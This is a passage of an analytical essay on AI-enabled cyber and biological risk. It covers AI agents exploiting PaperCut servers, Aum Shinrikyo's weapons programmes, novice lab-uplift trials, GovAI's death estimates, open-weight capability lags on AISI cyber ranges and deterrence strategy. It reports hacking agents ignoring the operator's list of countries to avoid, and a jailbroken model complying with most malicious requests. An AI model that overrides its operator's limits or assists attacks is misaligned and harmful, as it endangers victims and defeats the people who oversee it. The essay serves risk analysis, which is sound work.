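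The model's similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser all failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them. Its attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied on an additional, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The perfect record may therefore have depended partly on the luck of finding that one flaw.

No provider, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers described it as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would, and the providers either weren't looking or couldn't tell the difference. Small groups that can't afford their own chips will usually rent them, so hosting companies are the most promising place to detect this route.

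By then, a real campaign had already begun. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes AI agents that attacked PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. The agents compromised 440 installations in 48 countries, and at one point broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Markovic (2026) puts the number of victims at 395 organisations (*AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*).

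In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article for the venture capital firm a16z, Ezra and Zhang (2026) report that one person directed a few hundred agents running on a cheap open-weight model. The agents exploited flaws that had been public for four days. They went from an empty workspace to their first real break-in within four hours, and about half the victims were schools.

The operator had given the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, but they ignored it. Criminals often avoid targets in certain countries so that the police there won't pursue them. This campaign was therefore misuse with a small element of loss of control, and analysts who expect a gang to be cautious should allow for its agents being less so.

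A break-in doesn't earn anything by itself. The intruder still has to find something valuable or frighten the victim into paying, then launder the money, and victims such as schools rarely have much to pay with. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats October's wave of vulnerability disclosures as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert builds open models, which gives this concession some weight. But Lambert warns against reading too much into thefts like the one from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, because the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of hacks.

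### Aum Shinrikyo

Groups that want mass death are much rarer. The best-documented is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that came to believe it should hasten the apocalypse. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the cult's weapons work with help from former insiders. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek uses the same research to explain why its biological weapons work failed.

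The Aum cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. The head of its biological programme had pursued doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Righetti cites an estimate that Aum spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. South Africa is thought to have spent $30 million on its biological weapons programme and Iraq $80 million.

Aum first tried to make botulinum toxin, a poison produced by bacteria. It made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid and in 1990 sprayed large amounts near targets including an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning. In 1993 the cult sprayed tonnes of anthrax material, again with no known human casualties, probably because it had only a harmless vaccine strain.

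Aum had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, concludes that even terrorists with real scientific knowledge and plenty of money couldn't build a true weapon of mass destruction, though they could spread panic.

Danzig explained the difference between Aum's chemical and biological programmes in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Bleek thinks Aum would probably have failed even if it had obtained dangerous bacteria. It would have struggled to grow them, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to the bacteria, and its crude equipment would have spread them badly.

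AI could remove some of these obstacles more easily than others. An early RAND study, as reported by TechRound, blamed Aum's botulinum failure on a poor understanding of the bacterium and suggested that AI could "swiftly bridge such knowledge gaps". With a good model, the cult could probably have learned that its process was unlikely to work. But the model couldn't have supplied the missing bacteria, which the cult avoided buying from legitimate suppliers for fear that the police would trace the purchase.

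Better advice might also have made less difference than RAND suggested, because Aum tended to ignore bad news. It tested its botulinum liquid on mice, saw no effect, and sprayed it anyway. Bleek describes Aum as easily distracted, impatient with technical problems, and fascinated by plasma guns and earthquake machines. A more disciplined group with the same resources would be much more dangerous, with or without AI.

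The authorities missed an opportunity too. Neighbours complained about the smell when the cult sprayed its anthrax material from a roof, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

### Can AI teach laboratory skills?

AI models have outscored most specialists on written tests for some time. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and better than experts.

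*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled trial so far of AI's effect on work in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

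Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded and 55% of the internet group did. AI users also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

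The trial was too small to be conclusive, because Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the actual rates were far lower in both groups. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The AI models also lacked some of the public versions' safeguards, so the trial may have overstated how much help an ordinary user could get from them.

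Participants didn't always use the models well, and about 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. The models also made serious mistakes, often giving wrong genetic sequences and recommending the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case, because models and their users are both improving. Frontier models have become much stronger since the trial ended in August 2025, so its results are out of date for assessing a model released in late 2026.

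### GovAI's estimate of deaths

Righetti, who was also a senior author of the laboratory trial, tried to convert results of this kind into an estimate of deaths. The GovAI model covers only individuals and groups of up to five who make a virus and cause an epidemic, which it defines as more than 10,000 deaths. It therefore excludes states, anthrax and any group as large as Aum. It multiplies six factors:

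expected yearly deaths = number of people × laboratory success rate × success rate against real-world obstacles × share who try each year × chance of an epidemic × deaths if one occurs

Righetti estimated each factor from past cases, comparable events, interviews and surveys. About 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to try, and around 20% of them could make a virus in a laboratory. About 20 million people with enough money have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but only about 1% of them could do it. The model also accounts for people without such degrees and for obstacles outside the laboratory, and its final estimate is roughly 89,000 capable people.

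Very few STEM graduates would want to carry out a biological attack. Past biological plots suggested about one attempt a year for every 100 million graduates, while a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested ten times as many. Righetti chose a figure between the two for STEM graduates and a higher one for biologists, who are more likely to think of an attack and to expect it to succeed.

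The main AI scenario assumes a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 percentage points of STEM graduates to make an influenza virus within three months, and helps them produce attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Righetti then raised the success rates of all three groups and assumed that graduates and others would be twice as likely to try. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than the biologists.

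Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The table shows medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly chance, AI scenario | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
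| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, AI scenario | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

Expected deaths are an average over many possible years. Nobody would die this way in nearly all of those years, but millions could in a very few. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, assuming no new safeguards. If AI could also help people discover new viruses, the estimate rises to 52,000 deaths.

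Righetti describes the reviewers' medians as similar, which is fair for the chance of an epidemic, but views of what AI adds differ more. Righetti's expected deaths rise sevenfold in the AI scenario, while the experts' median rises by less than half, from 5,000 to 7,000. Some reviewers disagreed so strongly that their 90% ranges didn't overlap. All eleven had read Righetti's draft before giving their numbers, which probably moved their estimates towards Righetti's, so their agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be.

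Mid-2025 models don't seem to have reached the laboratory threshold. A rough calculation from the trial's counts suggests that AI could have raised the completion rate by at most about seven percentage points, less than the ten that Righetti requires. The comparison is loose, because the trial lasted eight weeks instead of three months and its tasks were simpler.

### Is skill still the obstacle?

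Many experts doubt that AI will make mass killing much more common. GNET, a research network on extremism, cites specialists who say biological weapons still require expertise, controlled materials and repeated practice. Others point to motive. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the US alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

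In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and struggle to write down. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. But Danzig says a trained person can follow a recipe in chemistry, so this example reveals little about growing a virus.

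The laboratory trial supports them better. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners because it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group managed it without AI. Many participants had more trouble choosing the right genetic sequences and reagents. That is a problem of knowledge as much as of practice, so better models could plausibly solve it.

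The argument from motive also has a gap. Attacks by biologists are rare, which shows that few biologists want to kill at random, but most of the people who do want to may lack the skill. A tool that gave them the skill would let them act on that motive. It might also create new motives, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to attack rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

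AI already supplies much of the skill needed for hacking. Criminals need no controlled materials for it and have plenty of motive, and the PaperCut campaign suggests that one person with a cheap model can now do the work of a team. For causing epidemics, the evidence points to a modest gain in skill from models that are now more than a year old, and the need for controlled materials and a lack of motive are still obstacles. If a new trial finds a larger gain, a developer can restrict or withdraw a hosted model but can't withdraw an open-weight one, so trials of an open-weight model's biological skills are most useful before its release.

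## Estimating how soon later actors catch up

Righetti's estimate of deaths depends heavily on how many people have a capability, and that number grows as the capability gets cheaper or someone publishes a model that has it. An analyst can use costs to estimate how soon actors who train their own models will catch up. For everyone else, the time open-weight models have taken to match closed ones is a more useful measure.

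### Why capabilities get cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the link between money and ability with a simple equation:

p = f(i)

Here *i* is what a developer spends on training compute, *p* is the performance of the finished model, and *f* is how efficiently the spending turns into performance. The price of chips affects how many computing operations the money buys, and the quality of the training methods affects how much performance those operations produce. Chips get cheaper and methods improve, so *f* rises over time.

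Each year, this rise lowers the spending needed to reach a given level of performance, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. The rise also increases the performance that a given budget buys, which they call the *performance effect*.

Performance here means something measurable, such as how accurately a model predicts text. A capability is what the model can do as a result, and it may appear suddenly when performance passes a threshold. Suppose that three developers have large, medium and small budgets, and that autonomous hacking appears at a certain threshold. Efficiency improves for all three, but the biggest spender gets the most performance at any given time, so it crosses the threshold first, followed by the medium developer and then the small one. By the time the other two cross it, the biggest spender may have reached a further capability,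 so they remain behind.

One exception is reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Extra spending can barely improve on that, so small developers can catch up. Another is that the first developer to have a capability may not be the first to notice it. Pilz and colleagues warn that, without rigorous testing, some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available, including to malicious users. Defenders would then have no time to prepare, even if every other developer was years behind.

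### A worked example

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train and the cost falls threefold a year. It costs about $333 million after one year and $111 million after two, and it comes within reach of a $100 million budget after 2.1 years. A developer with $10 million has to wait 4.2 years. The general formula is:

years to wait = log(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

For past years, it is reasonable to assume that the cost of reaching a given AI capability fell threefold a year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of slightly more than threefold a year.

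More recently, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) estimated that better methods halve the compute needed about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The computing power that a dollar bought in AI chips also doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew about 1.4-fold a year. If chips are still improving at that rate, the two trends together cut costs about fourfold a year.

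| Budget | Wait if costs fall threefold a year | Wait if costs fall fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| $10 million (RAND's ceiling for OC4) | 4.2 years | 3.3 years |
| $1 million (OC3) | 6.3 years | 5.0 years |
| $1,000 (OC1) | 12.6 years | 10.0 years |

RAND meant its spending ceilings for operations against AI companies, so they are only a rough guide to what such actors could spend on training. The fourfold rate is also uncertain, because the chip figure is old and methods may improve faster for some skills than for others. An error in the rate changes the estimates most for the poorest actors. Raising it from threefold to fourfold shortens the estimated catch-up time by about five months for the $100 million developer and by more than two and a half years for the amateur.

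Budgets also change over time. In the threefold case, by the time the $100 million developer gets the capability, $1 billion buys the leader what would have cost $10 billion at the start. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the largest investors were doubling their training budgets every two years. If the leader does that, it will be training models that would originally have cost about $21 billion, and it will be spending 21 times as much as the follower, up from ten times. A follower that doubled its budget every year would get the capability in 1.3 years instead of 2.1.

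The calculation also wrongly assumes that every developer benefits equally from better methods. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but released almost none of this information about GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy delays later developers, though distillation and stolen know-how can help them catch up sooner.

### What open release changes

The long waits in the table rarely apply to criminals, who can download a capable model once any developer publishes one. The amateur's ten-year wait then shrinks to the time a well-funded developer needs to catch up and publish its model.

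A publisher much poorer than the leader can still catch up quite soon. With costs falling fourfold a year, a publisher with a tenth of the leader's budget would need 1.7 years. If distillation makes its compute go five times as far, in line with Epoch AI's guess of "several times", the tenfold gap becomes twofold and closes in six months. The fivefold figure is an assumption, but the result is close to the lags that testers have measured.

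Someone who downloads the weights still needs computers that can run them. Moonshot says its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is in the class of models with three trillion parameters, or weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). At one byte per weight, the model would fill the memory of about 38 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and most lone attackers would have to rent those chips.

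An attacker who wants to run a model on a home computer has to wait for a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. That result is more than a year old and may not hold for the latest models. But it suggests analysts should estimate two lags for open-weight models, a shorter one for attackers who can rent or buy a lot of hardware and a longer one for those who can't or won't.

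### The July 2026 study

In its July 2026 study, AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. It looked for the closed model that each open-weight model matched, and counted the months between their release dates.

The first of the study's two parts tested models on 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a skill such as finding flaws in software or breaking encryption. Eighteen tasks suited technical people with little security experience, 25 suited people with one to three years' experience, 19 suited those with three to ten years, and eight suited experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

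The second part used *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses for the model to exploit. The main one, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released slightly less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier even when it was new.

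AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. That is the right choice for a threat model because an attacker can pick the best open model. In earlier internal tests, AISI found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gives the ranges less weight than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also couldn't tell whether a model stopped partway through a network because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep such a long plan going.

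A full attempt at a range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts would be valuable if failures were partly due to chance, but would add almost nothing if the model always got stuck at the same step. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, so its comparison may overstate how far behind a cheap model would be for an attacker with a fixed sum to spend.

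### Did the lag hold after the jumps of spring 2026?

In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would match these two.

The first evidence suggested that later actors might struggle to catch up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It never produced an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. On The Last Ones, a test that involves carrying out a multi-step attack, Kimi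 K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, although Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so much better at other tasks than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of that skill. This explanation is plausible but untested, and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 soon got much further at hacking.

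In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could do so. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start. They also compared whether the models had this kind of ability, which is a weaker test than whether they were equally good at it. Barry compared overall scores on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

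In December, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI ran both models on three new ranges with stronger security than its earlier ones and concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months later, in October.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the detailed results. The first range was a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine, and the attacker started inside it. Kimi completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, the attacker started outside the network with no passwords. Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts at a cost of around $42, while Mythos 5 never got past step 21. The third range had no deliberate route in, and neither model broke into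 it in 12 attempts.

With so few attempts, these results can't show which model is better. By a standard calculation, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. AISI also compared Kimi only with a model from June. If the older Mythos Preview would have done equally well on these ranges, the true lag would be longer than four and a half months.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong performance is puzzling because Moonshot had announced in October that it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities. The reduction may have been small, or it may have affected skills that AISI's ranges didn't cover, such as writing new attacks on software flaws. AISI also found that the model refused none of the tasks. A developer could in principle lengthen the lag by weakening a model before publishing it, but there is little evidence here that Moonshot lengthened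 it.

A steady lag also means that open-weight models improve as fast as closed ones. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the third range in every completed attempt. GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot on Epoch AI's general index by 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Adding the lag of four to seven months to that date suggests that an open-weight model will be able to break into the third range between late February and late May 2027, or somewhat earlier if GPT-6 Astra came out well before that issue. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier sometime in 2027.

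### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have measured the lag in general ability. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* quotes a range based on outside data.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
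| AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, on ranges only | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | General | Best available up to late 2025 | 4 to 8 months |
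| Raschka | General | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly | Best available in September 2026 | About 7 months |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's index but far behind on writing attacks. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do relatively worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Public benchmarks may therefore understate the lag. For a threat model, a test of the specific dangerous skill, even one that covers fewer tasks, is better than any general index.

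The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. For each day of its study period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This gave the average of four months. If Epoch AI had required the open model to score higher, the average would have been six months. That two-month difference is as large as the apparent gap between Epoch AI's general and hacking estimates.

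Averaging over every day also gives a longer lag than measuring on release days, because an open-weight model falls further behind until the next one comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 by 3 December. The release-day figure is better for forecasting when a particular capability will become public, while the average is better for estimating how far behind attackers are on a typical day.

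Test results also depend on how much effort testers put into getting the best from a model. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its July tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Such tuning can make a big difference. AISI's trends report compared plain models on programming tasks with agents, which combine a model with software for using tools and splitting up work, and found that in late 2024 the best such software raised average success rates by almost 40%. Historically, each new generation of plain models had not matched the best agents built on the previous generation, although the gap seemed to be closing by 2025. A skilled gang that builds good software around an open-weight model could therefore be less far behind than the tests suggest.

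The estimated lag depends on which dates are used. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale on 24 October but could not be downloaded until 4 November. Only the later date matters for an attacker who wants to avoid the developer's monitoring. The starting date is harder to establish because AI companies use models privately before releasing them and never release some. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic had used Mythos 5 internally for three months before June. The lag between the first holder and the public would then be about seven and a half months instead of four and a half. An analyst worried about a chief executive's private use of a model should count from the day it first worked, which outsiders seldom know.

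All of AISI's ranges are also easier to attack than a well-defended network, because no staff or automated systems respond to the attack and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Two models that perform equally on these ranges might perform very differently against a company that responds within minutes. The real lag is longer than four and a half months if closed models are better at avoiding detection. If active defenders would stop both models, neither has the capability yet, so the lag can't be measured.

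These figures could change because they depend on a few companies continuing to publish their best models. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out on 1 December. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the general lag would rise from around two or three months to around six.

### Why a hacking lag tells us little about biology

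AISI warns that its July study doesn't support inferences about other capabilities. The temptation to extrapolate is strongest for biology, because a biological attack could do far more damage than most hacking and no comparable series of measurements exists for it.

Tests of a model's hacking ability resemble real attacks fairly closely. A model that can break into a simulated network by itself can try the same thing on a real one, and testers know within hours whether the simulated attack worked. A biological attack requires a person to do laboratory work, so a model's score on a biology test measures only part of what an attacker needs.

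According to AISI's trends report, non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible one than people with only the internet. But in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, people with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than people without it. An open-weight model that gives slightly worse advice than the frontier may be just as useful to an attacker if written advice is no longer the main obstacle, and the lag that matters could then already be zero. But if the main obstacle is practical skill, an open-weight model could match the frontier on every written test and still leave most novices unable to do the work.

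The rule that the biggest spenders get capabilities first is also weaker in biology. AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts protein shapes, used about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI developed in the same year. Pilz and colleagues note that similar tools could play a crucial role in weapons development. A university laboratory could afford to train one, so a dangerous biological capability might first appear outside the leading AI companies and reach the public without a lag.

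Measuring the lag directly would require a laboratory trial comparing an open-weight model with closed models of different ages. Distinguishing between two models released five months apart would take many more participants than Hong and colleagues recruited, and newer models would probably have replaced both before the results came out. Until someone finds a better method, anyone building a threat model for biology should treat the lag as unknown and check whether their conclusions hold both for a lag of zero and for a lag of several years.

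## How the risk depends on who is first

A lag of five months may be harmless or disastrous, depending on who has the capability during that time and what it can do.

### Four first holders

Suppose an AI system can break into most computer networks on its own, and only one actor has it. The table compares four possible holders.

| First holder | What it could do with the lead | Could it stop others? | Who could stop it? |
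|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious company | Help defenders fix flaws, test the system, delay its release | Barely, since it controls only its own model | Its board, its government, and competitors that catch up |
| Careless company | Sell access widely or publish the weights | No, and it would probably help them catch up | Its government, if the law gives it the power |
| Democratic state | Protect its networks, spy, or disable an enemy's systems | At home by law, abroad through export controls or sabotage | Courts, legislators and voters, and rival states |
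| Authoritarian state | The same, and also search for dissidents at home | By the same means, with fewer legal limits | Mainly rival states |

Anthropic presents itself as the cautious company. Its paper *2028* (2026) reports that it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and that Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's wider strategy a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy good practices because they attract recruits. This gives Anthropic some influence, but only over companies that worry about their reputation.

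A cautious company also has little time to spare. In November Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

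A careless company may not intend harm, but it passes the capability on to people who do. Anthropic reports that when US government testers used a common jailbreaking technique on DeepSeek's R1-0528, it complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. If the first system to master hacking had safeguards that weak, defenders would have almost no time to prepare. The US government has so far relied largely on companies' goodwill, though a careless company is the least likely to police itself well. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "police yourselves".

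The two kinds of state differ mostly in their domestic checks. Courts and voters can stop a democratic government from using the system against its own citizens, though the dispute over Claude showed that courts may act slowly. These checks offer much less protection to foreigners, who can't vote and can rarely sue.

Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. This is plausible, but it assumes that the company would have kept the model private. Chinese companies often publish their weights. If this one had done so, American defenders, foreign spies and criminal gangs would all have got the model at about the same time, and the Chinese state would not have had an exclusive lead. Anthropic thought in May that Chinese companies were starting to keep their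 best models private, but Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic argues that the political systems that build the best AI will shape the rules for its use. It wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 by tightening export controls, disrupting distillation and adopting AI faster. It also expects China to negotiate more productively about safety if the United States is well ahead. Its confidence rests mostly on computing power. It cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much of it as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

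A lead that long would be several times larger than most of the gaps testers measured in 2026, when America already had far more compute. Anthropic attributes the smaller gaps to smuggling and distillation. If that is right, stricter enforcement should noticeably widen the gap within a year or two, which analysts could check.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. It isn't clear how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter, or how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. Anthropic's own paper warns against calling the competition a race, because there is no finish line at which one side wins for good.

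The argument is also weaker for repression than for conflict between states. A government that wants to read its citizens' messages needs a model good enough for the job, and a better model at a foreign company makes little difference to those citizens. An American lead would only delay that kind of misuse. A lead matters much more in hacking or war, where each side's system works against the other's.

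If a democracy got dangerous AI capabilities first, particular companies and officials would control them in practice. In January 2026 Amodei argued that democracies should never use AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda, and worried that military AI could leave too few "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. These limits would make a democratic first holder safer only if it accepted them.

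### Balancing power instead

People who distrust every possible monopolist prefer several holders that can check one another. This protects against a coup or a bid for domination by any one of them, as long as their capabilities stay roughly equal. But each extra holder is another potential attacker and another place from which the capability can leak.

One response is to make leaks less dangerous. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed *defensive acceleration*, which means investing heavily in technologies that protect people. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this approach in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

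In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare for AGI whatever course it takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The advantage is that nobody needs to predict who will be first. But rebuilding an electricity grid's defences takes years, so governments would have to start long before they knew which capability they were defending against.

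### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think rival states would prevent a monopoly by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out the reasoning, which has five steps:

1. A state with sole control of *superintelligence*, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work, might develop weapons that overcome even nuclear deterrence.
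2. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise that it would never use them.
3. The most plausible route to such a lead is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems.
4. Frontier projects need enormous data centres and fragile supply chains, and most companies have lax security, so capable states can disrupt them.
5. Rivals will therefore threaten to disrupt a recursion before it succeeds, and the threat should discourage anyone from starting one.

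The states would begin with spying. They would move to covert interference, and then to open attacks, only if a project continued. They would also tell each other what would provoke each step. Over time, inspections and jointly controlled off-switches could replace spying and sabotage.

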